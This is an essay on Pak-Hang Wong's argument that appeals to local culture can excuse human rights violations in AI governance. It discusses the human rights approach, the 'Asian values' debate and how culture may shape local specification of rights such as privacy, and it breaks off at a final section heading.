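# Pak-Hang Wong on Cultural Differences as Excuses in the Global Governance of AI

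## Wong's paper and the human rights approach to AI

"Cultural Differences as Excuses?" is a commentary by the philosopher Pak-Hang Wong on whether international human rights can serve as a common standard for artificial intelligence in societies with different values. The open-access paper came out online in the summer of 2020, when Wong worked at the University of Hamburg, and appeared in the December issue of *Philosophy & Technology* (volume 33, number 4, pages 705–715). Wong returned to the subject in a 2025 book chapter, *Global Governance of AI, Cultural Values, and Human Rights*.

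In *Cultural Differences as Excuses* (2020), Wong argues that malicious actors can appeal to local culture to ignore or justify violations of important values, by saying that the culture either lacks those values or holds conflicting ones. The paper's thesis is that the usual remedy, a universal standard of human rights, is incomplete until its supporters give culture a place in it.

### Rights, cultures and three views of how they relate

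Human rights are claims that every person has simply as a human being, chiefly against the state, such as the rights to a fair trial, to a private life and not to be tortured. Cultural values are the ideals and priorities that people in a society widely share but also dispute and revise. To see how philosophers disagree about the two, suppose a health ministry gives every patient's records to a company without asking the patients, and the company trains a diagnostic AI on them.

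Universalism is the view that some moral standards hold for all people, whatever their culture. A universalist might say that patients everywhere have a claim over what others do with their records, so the ministry wrongs them whether they live in Oslo or Jakarta. Universalists can still accept that health laws differ between countries. In *The Relative Universality of Human Rights*, the political scientist Jack Donnelly (2007) defends universal rights and holds that, properly understood, they leave considerable space for national and cultural differences.

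Cultural relativism is the view that moral standards hold only relative to a culture, so nobody can judge a culture by outside standards. A relativist would ask what the patients' own society thinks of the ministry's arrangement. If that society approves, a critic from elsewhere has no valid grounds for objecting. The fact that societies differ about privacy doesn't establish relativism, since a universalist can accept it and reply that some societies are mistaken.

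Ethical pluralism lies in between. It holds that several sets of values can be legitimate, within limits. A pluralist could accept both a country where doctors ask each patient for consent and one where an elected health board decides for everyone, but still condemn a country where nobody asks and nobody can object. Pluralism takes several forms. Charles Ess (2020), writing in the same volume of *Philosophy & Technology* as Wong, uses the term "ethical pluralisms" for frameworks for interpreting the differences between ethical outlooks and between cultural norms. In a basic version, people who find no common ground leave their differences unresolved. This comes close to relativism, but pluralism remains a separate position because it limits which values can be legitimate.

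### How the human rights approach works

The human rights approach to AI is a form of universalism based on international law. Its supporters hold that international human rights should be the basic standard for judging and governing AI everywhere. The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha set out this approach in a paper that was circulating as a draft by April 2020. Smuha had coordinated the expert group that wrote the European Commission's 2019 guidelines on trustworthy AI. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Research summary* (2020), she observes that if "good AI" means different things in different cultures, consumers can buy whatever fits their own morals, but regulators need a shared framework, which pushes them towards values that hold for everybody. The Commission's group settled on human rights as something all its members could accept.

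In an abstract reproduced in The Living Library's *Beyond a Human Rights-based approach to AI Governance*, Smuha offers human rights as a "morally objective compass" and promises to rebut the charges that they are too Western, too individualistic, too narrow and too abstract. Lane observes in *Clarifying Human Rights Standards through Artificial Intelligence Initiatives* that support for the approach has since grown among academics and practitioners. Kate Jones (2023) gave a fuller statement of the approach in *AI governance and human rights*, a report for the London policy institute Chatham House.

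The approach starts from texts that states have already agreed on. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 lists the rights but is not a treaty. Two covenants of 1966, one on civil and political rights and one on economic, social and cultural rights, make most of these rights binding on the states that ratify them. Regional treaties such as the European Convention on Human Rights also set up courts, and many national constitutions repeat the same rights. For AI, Jones puts the most emphasis on privacy and data protection, and on equality and non-discrimination, followed by autonomy and social rights.

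States carry most of the duties. They must not violate rights through their own use of AI, such as in policing or in decisions about welfare and immigration, and they must take reasonable steps to stop companies from violating rights. Companies have a lighter responsibility to respect rights under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. They are supposed to find out in advance how a product may affect people's rights in any country. The Commission's guidelines apply this idea to AI by saying that the makers of a system that might harm someone's rights should carry out an assessment, much as European data protection law already requires for risky uses of personal data. The guidelines also call for oversight before deployment, records that an auditor can trace, consultation with the people concerned, and redress when something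 goes wrong.

Few rights are absolute, so applying them often means deciding when a government may restrict one. The Chatham House report illustrates this with the right of peaceful assembly in the covenant on civil and political rights. The UN committee that supervises the covenant first asks whether the state has interfered with the right. If so, it asks whether the interference has a basis in law and is necessary for, and proportionate to, one of the aims that the covenant permits, such as public safety or the rights of others.

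The Court of Appeal of England and Wales applied a test of this kind to live facial recognition in August 2020. Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, had challenged its use by South Wales Police. The judges found that the interference with his privacy lacked a sufficient legal basis, because the rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to set up the cameras. But they rejected the argument that the scanning was disproportionate, and they did not forbid the technology. This fits Jones's general view that human rights law limits how the police configure and use facial recognition but does not ban it outright.

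### Why supporters prefer rights to lists of principles

The main alternative to the human rights approach has been lists of ethical principles. Companies, governments and civil society groups have written many of these lists, most of which make little use of human rights. Many omit rights altogether, and only about 15 per cent of those that mention them use them as a framework, according to the Chatham House report.

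Jones's complaint is partly about content. Ethics is a branch of philosophy with many possible versions, and the ethics lists differ in both substance and vocabulary. So a company doesn't know which standard to meet, the public doesn't know what to expect, and a firm that mainly wants a good reputation can pick the version that suits it. Human rights have settled texts and some seventy years of interpretation, which is an advantage, though a smaller one for AI than for older subjects. Jones concedes that the limits of freedom of thought remain unclear, because hardly anyone needed to define them before the online influence industry existed. Lawyers also don't usually count the explanation of automated decisions, which the ethics lists commonly include, as a human right, although they might derive it from existing duties to give people reasons.

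The human rights approach also has a claim to legitimacy, because every state is party to at least some of the core human rights treaties and every UN member takes part in the Human Rights Council's periodic review of its record. Chatham House adds that relations between the major powers are now so poor that they are unlikely to agree on new norms, so it makes sense to use the ones they have. This argument seems to me more likely to persuade a diplomat than a philosopher.

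Ratification is also less complete than the word "consensus" suggests. The two leading AI powers have each signed but not ratified one of the two main human rights treaties. China has not ratified the covenant on civil and political rights, and the United States has not ratified the covenant on economic, social and cultural rights.

Supporters of the human rights approach put most weight on remedies. People can take rights violations to domestic courts, regional courts and UN bodies, but they cannot sue over a broken ethical principle. How useful these remedies are depends on where people live. In July 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled in favour of Nikolay Glukhin, whom the Moscow police had tracked down with facial recognition after a one-man protest on the metro, but Russia had already left the European Convention. Asia has no regional human rights court. The appeal to remedies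 is therefore strongest as an argument for a global standard in Europe, which has most of the working institutions.

The approach leaves governments some discretion, which European lawyers call the margin of appreciation, and how much depends on the right. In the Chatham House report's examples, governments have no discretion over torture or slavery, a narrow margin over general bans on protest, and a wider one over whether to punish protesters who deliberately disrupt ordinary life. Critics say this discretion weakens rights, while defenders answer that the authorities closest to a case understand it best, as the Montreal AI Ethics Institute reports in its account of Smuha. The discretion belongs to governments, whose preferences may differ from those of the cultures they claim to speak for.

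Canca (2019), in *AI & Global Governance*, called replacing ethics with the Universal Declaration a shortcut that does not solve the problem. Jones would partly agree, since the Chatham House report treats rights as a baseline to which others may add ethical rules. Smuha warns that a rights-based framework may fail unless lawmakers clarify how rights apply to AI, write more concrete rules where needed, strengthen enforcement, and secure the social infrastructure that makes rights possible.

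### Human rights in today's global AI instruments

Since Wong's paper appeared, states have written human rights into several international texts on AI. In November 2021, UNESCO's member states adopted the non-binding Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. Its first value is respect for human rights, fundamental freedoms and human dignity. The drafters also took cultural difference into account, including diversity and inclusiveness among the values and culture among the policy areas.

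The Council of Europe, which drew up the European Convention on Human Rights, went further in 2024 with a Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. It is the first binding international treaty on AI, and states outside Europe can join. Its parties must keep the use of AI consistent with human rights throughout a system's life. But the treaty does not cover national defence, parties need not apply it to activities that protect national security, and each party may choose whether to apply the treaty's obligations to private companies or use other measures. The digital rights group Access Now complains in *UN Global Digital Compact* that the exceptions in this treaty and in the European Union's AI Act "make a mockery" of rights-based governance. The wording is harsh, but security agencies and private companies are responsible for many of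 the uses of AI that most worry human rights lawyers.

The newest and broadest forum is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly created it by consensus in August 2025, in resolution 79/325, and opened it to every member state, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The resolution has seven themes, which the Global Digital Rights Coalition (2026) reproduces in its submission to the Dialogue. One theme is "protection and promotion of human rights", while culture comes under another, the "social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications of AI". A delegation can therefore discuss human rights and culture separately. Wong objected to roughly this separation in the academic literature.

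Delegations from 163 countries attended the first Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It produced a summary by the two co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, and no binding commitments. They saw four areas of emerging agreement, which UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

- AI holds promise for development but has wide implications, cultural ones among them.
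- Gaps in computing power, data and skills shape which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
- Governments and companies must consider human rights, and the protection of children in particular, throughout the AI life cycle.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

The delegations' statements show less agreement. Yohannes Eneyew Ayalew, José-Miguel Bello y Villarino and Fleur Johns reviewed a number of them in *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). They found no reference to human rights, dignity or freedom in the statements of Japan, Türkiye, or the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay called for AI "grounded in international human rights law". The three scholars conclude that jurisdictions disagree on the need for a rights-based approach, and that access to the technology is a more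 promising basis for commitments.

There is a division, but it doesn't fall neatly between Western and non-Western countries. Uruguay spoke up for human rights even though the Group of 77, to which it belongs, left them out. Japan had signed the Council of Europe's convention the year before, so not mentioning rights in one short statement hardly means it rejects them. Such omissions are weak evidence of what a government believes, and even weaker evidence of what its people value.

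Supporters of the human rights approach want the second UN Global Dialogue on AI, which will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, to be based more firmly on human rights. At the Geneva meeting, the Freedom Online Coalition, an alliance of 41 countries, asked governments and companies to base AI governance on international human rights law, according to Media Rights Agenda's *Freedom Online Coalition Welcomes UN Global Dialogue on AI*. The Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* calls for human rights standards to underlie every discussion in the Dialogue, including those on its other themes.

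## When an appeal to culture is an excuse

Wong describes two kinds of excuse, here called absence claims and conflict claims. Someone makes an absence claim by saying that the local culture lacks a value; the example in *Cultural Differences as Excuses* is privacy. Someone makes a conflict claim by saying that the culture holds a conflicting value, for instance that state intervention is good.

### Two arguments with a missing step

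Suppose that a city installs face-recognition cameras in its metro stations and market squares, and the police keep a record of who passes. Some residents complain. An official replies that privacy is not a local value, because people here have always lived close together and known each other's business. Written out, this absence claim has one premise:

1. People in this city do not value privacy.
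2. Conclusion: the city may record their movements without regard to privacy.

The complaints continue, so the official now says that public order ranks higher. This is a conflict claim:

1. People in this city value public order more than privacy.
2. The cameras improve public order at some cost to privacy.
3. Conclusion: the city may install the cameras.

Neither conclusion follows. The premises are about what people value and what the cameras do, while the conclusions are about what the city may do to people. The absence claim needs a further premise, such as "if people don't value a thing, nobody wrongs them by taking it away". That premise is doubtful. A resident who has never thought about privacy can still lose her job because a camera recorded her going into a union office. And if some residents do care about privacy, their indifferent neighbours can't waive the claim on their behalf.

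The official could get the missing premise from cultural relativism, but would then have to defend relativism as well as cite a fact about the city. It would be better to argue that the residents voted for the cameras, but that argument rests on the vote rather than on culture, and it still needs an account of what a majority may do to a minority.

The conflict claim is harder to dismiss, because human rights law allows governments to restrict privacy for the sake of public safety. But the official hasn't said how much privacy residents would lose, or how much order they would gain. Someone who values health above money still won't spend her savings on a cough sweet, and residents who rank order above privacy can still object to cameras that catch few thieves and store everyone's face for ten years. By ranking privacy below public order, the official also concedes that privacy is a value,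 which is inconsistent with the other claim.

The philosopher Benedict Shing Bun Chan makes a related point about scholars who find distinctive community values in Confucianism and in Ubuntu, a southern African ethic of relationships, and conclude that the West should learn from them. Chan argues that even if they have read both cultures correctly, this would not justify their conclusion. Chan would justify human rights by their consequences instead. The point also counts against some defenders of privacy, because even if everyone in the city treasured it, that alone wouldn't prove they had a right to it.

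### Who speaks for the culture?

An honest official and a cynical one can use the same words, and the step is missing either way. But it is still useful to know when to be suspicious. Four questions make a rough test. It is a suggestion rather than an established method, and its questions draw mostly on the human rights debates of the 1990s:

- Who speaks for the culture?
- Do its members disagree?
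- Who gains?
- Can the people under the cameras object?

According to the Carnegie Council's *The Validity of a Cultural Approach to Human Rights* (1996), scholars at a workshop on human rights in East Asia argued that no country has a single national culture. When a government invokes a cultural value, people therefore need to know which culture it means and who sets the standards for interpreting it. The workshop defined culture as "an ongoing, historically extended argument about the good of a community". That definition implies that people within a culture will disagree, so an official who reports that everybody agrees has probably not consulted them. For example, shopkeepers may want surveillance cameras after a run of burglaries, while members of a religious minority may object to a camera pointed at the door of their temple.

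Who gains from an appeal to culture is weaker evidence that it is an excuse. The police and the camera supplier gain, but so do the shopkeepers if burglaries fall. Gain should count against the official mainly when the people who describe the culture also benefit from that description and bear none of the burden.

The most important question is whether people can object, because the answer affects how much anyone can learn from the other questions. Residents' silence is some evidence that they accept the cameras if they can petition, sue or vote the official out without risk, but very little if protesters lose their jobs. In a talk the Carnegie Council published as *Does Culture Matter?* (1998), a Sudanese scholar argued that people who speak in the name of a culture need civil and political rights to defend their right to speak for it.

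A relativist may object that this assumes a Western freedom, free speech. I think the objection has some force if we treat free speech as a moral standard, but less if the question is about evidence. The official has made a factual claim about what the residents value, and nobody can check it where the residents can't safely answer.

### The "Asian values" dispute

Governments and scholars argued over much the same claims in the 1990s. Lee Kuan Yew, then Singapore's senior minister, and others held that UN human rights texts were insensitive to "Asian values" such as family, community, social harmony and respect for leaders, as Nickel (2020) recounts in *Human Rights*. Xiaorong Li (1998), in *"Asian Values" and the Universality of Human Rights*, sorted the official statements into four claims:

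- **Rights are culturally specific.** In a 1991 white paper the Chinese government attributed countries' different understandings of human rights to their history, social system, culture and level of development.
- **The community comes before the individual.** Singapore's government called an emphasis on community "a key survival value" for the country.
- **Social and economic rights come before civil and political ones.** The Chinese white paper described food and warm clothing as the fundamental demands of a people who had long gone without.
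- **Rights are a matter of national sovereignty.** Other states should therefore not interfere.

The appeals to community and to economic rights are conflict claims. The claim that rights are culturally specific is closer to an absence claim, since it implies that Asia lacks the conditions that produced human rights in the West. The appeal to sovereignty isn't really about culture, because a government could make it even if its whole population agreed with the foreign critics.

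Li answers that an idea can suit places other than where it originated, and notes that the same leaders willingly imported capitalist markets. Li's objection to the claim about community, which seems to me more useful for AI, is that governments equated the community with the state and the state with the current regime, so that criticism of the regime became an offence against the people. The camera official does the same if "public order" means, in part, having no demonstrations against the mayor.

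In the spring of 1993, Asian governments met in Bangkok to prepare for that June's World Conference on Human Rights in Vienna. Their *Bangkok Declaration* recognised human rights as "universal in nature" but asked others to bear national and regional particularities in mind. Asian activists had hoped for much more. Samuel (1993), in *Contestation in Vienna*, accused the governments of trying to dilute the universality of rights. HURIGHTS Osaka's *Teaching Human Rights* records that political leaders disagreed as well. Kim Dae-jung, later president of South Korea, was a prominent opponent of the "Asian values" argument. Anyone who claimed to speak for Asia in 1993 was therefore disregarding the views of many Asians.

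In Vienna, countries including Singapore, Malaysia, China and Iran asked for allowances for cultural and economic differences. According to Nickel, Western representatives tended to see this as an excuse for repression. The conference reached a compromise that states should bear such differences in mind but have a duty to protect all human rights, whatever their political, economic and cultural systems.

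Much of the dispute was about how to rank rights rather than whether they exist. Nickel points out that the proponents of Asian values wanted to play down certain rights, chiefly the fundamental freedoms and democratic participation, not to abolish human rights altogether. The Carnegie Council workshop similarly concluded that no government publicly defends slavery or genocide, but that cultures often differ over which other rights take priority. Governments may not act on the ranking they profess, however. The workshop report found little evidence that Asian governments gave special attention to the economic and social rights they claimed to put first.

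Donald Emmerson, a specialist on Southeast Asia, used the 1990 World Values Survey to try to find out what the public thought. As a group, respondents in China, India, Japan and South Korea gave order a "somewhat higher priority" than respondents in eighteen Western countries did, and gave participation and freedom a somewhat lower one. The camera official would need evidence of this kind, but this evidence is rather modest. Emmerson conceded that some respondents may not have trusted the promise of anonymity. Other participants objected that the survey forced people to rank aims they might want together, since it is hard to resist rising prices without freedom of speech.

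The philosopher Roger Ames and Jack Donnelly, a defender of universal human rights, debated human rights in China in the journal *Ethics & International Affairs*. In *Continuing the Conversation on Chinese Human Rights*, Ames (1997) emphasised China's cultural differences and criticised universal human rights, particularly Donnelly's version of them. But he thought dialogue would bring China gains in political and individual rights and give the United States a greater sense of civic virtue.

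Donnelly (1997), in *Conversing with Straw Men While Ignoring Dictators*, replied that culture is not static, and that political and economic forces shape both culture and people's rights. He attributed China's failure to recognise the Universal Declaration more to a corrupt and dictatorial regime than to Confucianism. He also complained that Ames relied on the agreeable parts of the Chinese past and never tried to show that Confucianism would protect people from officials better than human rights do.

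Donnelly seems right about the cause of the abuses and about what Ames still had to show. But blaming the regime doesn't settle whether Confucian ideas could help reform it. In a paper for the 1996 workshop, Ames had found Confucian parallels to many human rights concepts and suggested that shame might control behaviour better than law. That might be true even if China's rulers had no interest in Confucius.

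### Privacy in Chinese writing on AI ethics

The absence claim has a factual premise that researchers can check. Zhu (2022) did so for Chinese academic writing in *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics?*. Zhu searched China's main academic database for "AI ethics" in articles published from 2011 to 2020 in journals listed in a leading Chinese social science index. The search returned 328 articles, nearly all from 2019 and 2020. Zhu removed irrelevant articles, read the other 262 line by line, and coded the issues, examples, proposals and guidelines in each, along with the authors' gender and affiliation.

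Privacy was the most discussed issue (a count of 99), followed by equality (95) and threats to human agency (88). Zhu concludes that this contradicts the view that people in China are not concerned about privacy. The scholars also made more proposals for binding law (69) than for ethical principles (52), and they cited the European Union's data protection regulation more often than any other guideline.

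These findings refute the strong form of the absence claim, that privacy has no place in Chinese thinking about AI. They are much weaker evidence of what the public thinks. The authors were academics, almost all in the social sciences or philosophy and many at elite eastern universities, and scholars may take up a topic because foreign colleagues are writing about it. They can also discuss privacy without valuing it highly. Zhu cites two studies of online opinion about AI in China with different results. One found a good deal of worry about humanity's long-term future, while the other found mostly talk of economic potential and little critical debate.

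The articles also contained very little on government-initiated systems, such as facial recognition for surveillance or social credit, which is where the camera example would most need evidence. Most of their examples of scandals involved foreign companies. Zhu suggests that scholars may be avoiding controversy or that journals may be filtering out criticism, but did not test either explanation. So we can't tell from the study whether these scholars accept state surveillance or just don't write about it.

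### An appeal to culture that asks more of the state

Wong himself has appealed to Chinese culture, but in a very different way from the official. *AI for Social Good, AI for Datong* (Wong, 2021) starts from the active role that the Chinese state and companies such as Tencent have taken in using technology "for good". Critics of similar projects in the West object that people in liberal societies disagree about what is good, and that engineers tend to treat social problems as technical ones. Wong asks whether Confucian philosophy can answer these objections.

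Wong argues that Confucianism doesn't separate the right from the good as sharply as liberalism does. In Confucianism, the right and the good both depend on *dao*, the proper way to live, which gives "good" a definite content. Harmony requires people to balance the interests of everyone involved, which is different from complete agreement or unprincipled compromise. The ideal society is *datong*, or Grand Union, which a classical text describes as a world that belongs to everyone and in which the old, the orphaned and the sick receive care. Wong derives three requirements for AI: it should serve the general public rather than particular groups, be motivated by care for all, and change people and social conditions so that the problems don't arise.

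Wong's argument is philosophical, and he does not claim that Confucian values actually guide the Chinese government or explain public support for its policies. He also accepts as justified the concern that official talk of "the good" is mere rhetoric to legitimise state control.

Wong applies the requirements to the Health Code apps, which China introduced during the COVID-19 pandemic to rate people green, amber or red and restrict their movement based on the rating. He rejects the idea that people used the apps only because the state coerced them or because they didn't care about privacy. He points to the backlash when authorities tried to extend the apps to other purposes. The backlash is some evidence about the public, which Zhu's study could not provide. Wong concludes that the apps could count as AI for datong, but only with safeguards against such extensions, transparency about the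 reasons for the apps and how they work, and proper help for the people they restrict. He leaves open whether the apps make people more or less trusting.

The camera official used culture to escape an obligation. If the official appealed to datong as Wong does, the city would have new obligations to use the cameras only for their stated purpose, publish its reasons and look after the people the cameras flagged. Accepting these obligations seems to me a better sign of sincerity than the official's tone of voice.

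Wong's account still has weaknesses. He doesn't say who decides whether a system meets the requirements, or what a resident can do if the cameras mistake her for someone else. On his reading, Confucians would deny that the social good is deeply contested, which is hard to maintain when the city's residents are contesting it. The classical passage he quotes also assigns men their work and women their homes, which he doesn't discuss. Donnelly's complaint about selecting only the agreeable parts of a tradition applies here too, though a Confucian could answer that traditions survive by being revised.

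Sincere appeals to culture also come from people who hold no office. Participants in the study *Lost in Translation* (2026) described AI governance frameworks that impose a single interpretation of ethical values and override local legal and cultural systems. They wanted communities to help write the rules and to control their own data. Residents who made that demand about the cameras could accept that they have a right to privacy and still want a say in what it requires in their city. They would be asking for local specification of the right rather than an exemption from it.

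## Why human rights need an account of culture

Residents who accept a right to privacy but want a say in what it requires in their city are putting a question to the human rights approach. Wong's main argument is that supporters of the approach were poorly placed to answer in 2020, because they had paid too little attention to culture. In the abstract of *Cultural Differences as Excuses*, the argument runs roughly as follows:

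1. Supporters intend the human rights approach to be a universal and globally enforceable framework for AI.
2. They have neglected the challenge from cultural differences, or left out what cultural diversity implies for their proposals.
3. Human rights theorists have long recognised that cultural pluralism matters for human rights.
4. So the approach may not apply straightforwardly in "non-Western" contexts, and critics may call it philosophically incomplete as long as it does not account for the role of culture, or for its lack of a role.

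The argument does not depend on the point about theorists, but that point makes the neglect surprising and suggests that much of the missing work already exists, for instance in the literature on Asian values that Nickel surveys.

The charge of incompleteness is milder than it appears. Wong writes of the "(non-) role of culture", so a universalist could accept all four steps and complete the approach by arguing that culture has no role. Wong's thesis is the stronger claim that considering cultural values is essential to the approach "for both philosophical and instrumental reasons".

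### The philosophical reason

Wong does not spell out the philosophical or the instrumental reason in the abstract. The philosophical reason is plausibly about what justifies a human right and what the right requires, and the instrumental reason is plausibly about whether people accept the right and governments follow it.

The paper's keywords include "human dignity" and "universal human interests", which correspond to two familiar ways of justifying human rights. On the first view, people have rights because every human being has a worth that nobody may trade away. On the second, they have rights because some things, such as health or freedom from humiliation, matter so much in any human life that other people have duties to protect them. If a company reads a patient's file without asking her, a defender of dignity will object that it treated her as a thing to be used, while a defender of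 interests will point out that she could lose her job.

On either account, culture can help determine what the right requires. Everyone has an interest in not being shamed, but a record of psychiatric treatment may end a woman's chances of marriage in one town and matter to nobody in another. The two towns can therefore recognise the same right but need to protect different data most closely.

Dignity has its own problems as a foundation. Rueda, Ausín and colleagues (2025), in *Why dignity is a troubling concept for AI ethics*, distinguish the status that people earn by rank, manners or virtue from the intrinsic worth that all humans have. Writers on AI often don't say which they mean. They have used dignity to argue both for and against care robots for the elderly, and the European Union's AI Act uses the word six times without defining it. If intrinsic dignity is inviolable, it is unclear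 how a machine could damage it. The most charitable reading of the claim that one did is that someone treated a person as if she had no dignity. Rueda and colleagues would prefer critics to name the concrete harm, such as discrimination or loss of autonomy. They also trace the concept to Western philosophy and Christianity, and leave open whether a global AI ethics needs it.

Where courts have settled the main questions, a lawyer can reasonably reply that vague foundations do no harm if the rights built on them are specific. The judges in the South Wales case, for example, could examine the rules for watchlists without a theory of dignity. But for many uses of AI, courts haven't settled those questions. Mathias Risse, a philosopher at Harvard, warns that human rights only seem to offer a way around unsettled philosophical questions, and that people who use them this way adopt commitments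 without stating or justifying them.

Chan's proposal to justify human rights by their consequences would avoid both foundations. *A preliminary consequential evaluation of the roles of cultures in human rights* illustrates the proposal with the rights to health and privacy. But a consequentialist who weighs the lives saved by sharing medical records against the damage from exposure still has to know how much damage exposure does, which depends partly on local attitudes. So culture can help determine what a right requires even if it plays no part in justifying that right.

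### The instrumental reason

In *Three challenges for a global AI ethics*, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh (2025) points out that non-Western countries may criticise global rules as colonialism by other means and may also block their enforcement. *Neuroethics and AI ethics* (2024) similarly warns that a framework that assumes a uniform culture may fail in practice. One participant in *Lost in Translation* described the resentment behind such predictions, saying that outsiders call a value good if it aligns with Western values and bad if it doesn't, and then explain to everyone else what human rights are.

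These are reasonable predictions, but none of the three works measured whether people comply better with rules that take account of their culture. A ministry could also easily satisfy the instrumental reason by translating its existing rules into local idiom and adding a proverb, without changing their substance.

The instrumental and philosophical reasons can conflict. Suppose a government will sign a treaty on AI only if the right to privacy does not apply to its police. Agreeing to those terms would gain acceptance but defeat much of the right's purpose. A supporter who cared only about the number of signatures might still agree, so the philosophical reason has to limit the instrumental one.

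### Are human rights too Western to begin with?

Wong's charge of neglect fits some supporters less well than others. Smuha, whose paper the Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarised before Wong's appeared, had already promised to answer the "too Western" charge. The weaker version of Wong's complaint, that supporters left out the implications of cultural diversity, is harder to answer this way, because someone can show that privacy is not a Western invention without saying what a hospital in Jakarta must do to protect it.

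*The Assault on Universal Human Rights from Intercultural Education* (2026) uses the history of the Universal Declaration to answer the charge that human rights are "too Western". It grants that the concept of human rights developed first in the West. But the UN secretariat began work on the Declaration by collecting constitutions and other rights documents from around the world. The Canadian lawyer John Humphrey and his team drew up a list of 48 rights from these documents. Half of the eighteen countries on the drafting commission were non-Western. Peng-chun Chang, a Chinese philosopher, and Charles Malik, a Lebanese one, dominated its debates over seven drafts. In the final vote, 48 countries were in favour, eight abstained and none opposed. Only Saudi Arabia abstained for cultural reasons, chiefly over equal rights in marriage and the right to change religion.

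The UN had only 58 members when it adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, and much of Africa and Asia was still under colonial rule. Later evidence partly addresses this lack of representation. The Declaration influenced some ninety constitutions, many of them in newly independent countries. In a 2023 Open Society Foundations survey of 36,344 people in 30 countries, respondents in Britain, France and Germany were among the least likely to agree that human rights reflect their values. Nearly all the countries in the top half of the ranking were outside the West.

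That is good evidence against the idea that non-Western publics reject human rights, but we can learn little from it about what they take a particular right to mean. Two people can both endorse human rights and still disagree about whether privacy forbids cameras in the market. Coeckelbergh credits Wong with showing that interpretations of human rights can differ and conflict, and support for the general list, however broad, will not settle those conflicts.

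Coeckelbergh raises the deeper worry that people in cultures which put the community first may not consider individual rights so important. *The Assault on Universal Human Rights from Intercultural Education* replies that a universal right always brings duties, because whoever claims it must respect the same right in everybody else, and concludes that human rights rest on a "collectivistic" conception of people. Rights do bring these duties, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because a system of mutual duties can still let one person's claim override the wishes of the whole community, which is what communitarians object to.

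The legal scholar Lan Cao (2022) recounts in *Weaponizing Culture to Undermine International Women's Rights* that the drafters argued about this in 1947. Yugoslavia's delegate held that the collective interest takes priority. Malik answered that the person matters more than any national or cultural group. Hansa Mehta of India wanted to get out of this "maze of ideology" and affirm the rights without deciding which came first. Her advice makes sense for a committee that has to finish a text, but it leaves the philosophical question unresolved.

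### One right to privacy, three arrangements

Donnelly responds to cultural difference by asking at what level a right is universal, an approach that *The Assault on Universal Human Rights from Intercultural Education* takes up under the name "relative universalism". At the level of concepts, for example, everyone has a right to privacy. At the level of interpretation, societies may differ over what counts as a violation, although some interpretations are more defensible than others. They may differ most at the level of implementation, in the laws and offices that protect the right.

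Interpretation matters because human rights texts are so general. The Universal Declaration forbids "arbitrary interference" with privacy. Global Solutions Initiative's *Artificial Intelligence Needs an Ethics Framework* asks whether it is arbitrary to collect data in a public space with a warning but without consent. People can reasonably disagree, so the human rights approach will need institutions where they can deliberate about what rights mean. Here, "local specification" means the outcome of that deliberation, which is what a general right requires in a particular society, including its limits and the institutions that protect it.

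Suppose that hospitals in three countries want to let a company train a diagnostic AI on patients' records.

In the first country, each patient gets a form. The company receives only the records of those who sign, and a data protection authority hears complaints.

In the second, an elected district board decides for everyone after public hearings. The hospital removes names, and the company may use the records only for diagnosis and must delete them afterwards. Any patient can withdraw her record without giving a reason, and a court can overrule the board. This arrangement might suit the participants in *Lost in Translation* who said that people often make privacy decisions collectively, considering the well-being and reputation of the family or community.

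In the third, the health minister appoints a Council for Community Privacy. It meets in private and has approved every request so far, including those from insurers and the police. Patients can't withdraw, which the minister justifies by saying that the community has already consented.

Patients in the first two countries can find out what happens to their records, refuse, and get someone independent to stop a misuse. In the third, no use of the records would ever count as arbitrary, so the right forbids nothing, even though the country has a collective body and uses the language of community, as the second does. The tests of necessity and proportionality that Chatham House recommends would quickly reveal this. A judge would ask what legitimate aim the sale to insurers serves and whether a smaller disclosure would achieve it, and the council has never had to consider either question. The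 consent forms and the district board could both pass these tests, and local values properly count in choosing between them.

The case is harder if the second country lets each household decide instead of the board. A family that keeps its records from the company protects all its members against strangers. But a daughter who has asked for contraception may need privacy from her father more than from any company, and if the household decides together, he will see her file. A defensible specification would therefore let a community decide what companies can see but leave each adult in control of what relatives can see.

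### Cultural exceptions and women's rights

Cao is concerned with cases like the daughter's and argues against any cultural exception for practices that harm human rights. Cao asks readers to imagine a society that keeps boys illiterate, marries them off as children and denies men property and the vote in the name of deep tradition. Cao thinks nobody would accuse that society's critics of failing to understand cultural pluralism, though people do make that accusation when the victims are women.

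Cao also points to other fields, where governments and lawyers set culture aside. The World Trade Organization rejected Canada's cultural defence of measures to protect its magazines from American competition. Legal reformers who export rules against insider trading make no exception for societies that expect people to share a good tip with their relatives. If people treat culture as precious only when women's equality is at stake, their appeal to it is suspect. But the inconsistency could be corrected by respecting culture either less in human rights or more in other fields. An indigenous activist from the Philippines whom Cao quotes would presumably want more respect for it in trade.

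Cao objects even to the mild proposal that less brutal forms of subordination should fall within a margin of appreciation. The defence of relative universalism cites an awkward example, *A, B and C v. Ireland* (2010), in which the European Court of Human Rights found no violation when Ireland refused abortions to two women who sought them for reasons of health and well-being. The judges gave weight to the country's "profound moral and ethical values" about the life of the unborn. Irish voters repealed the constitutional ban in 2018, with about two thirds in favour.

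The Irish government had better evidence about its culture than most governments do, because a similar majority had put the ban into the constitution in 1983. Still, the two women suffered under a moral consensus that didn't last another decade. Cao's claim that cultures are mixed and always changing fits this history. It gives courts a reason to treat deference to local values as provisional, and to look closely at cases where the people harmed are a minority or have had little say.

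None of this rules out local specification, which sets out how a government should comply with a right rather than releasing it from the right, as an exception would. Cao says that the article does not target culture or cultural pluralism, and the district board from the hospital example would not conflict with it. But governments can present an exception as a specification, and the Irish case shows that reasonable people may disagree about which it is.

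### Culture as something people have a right to

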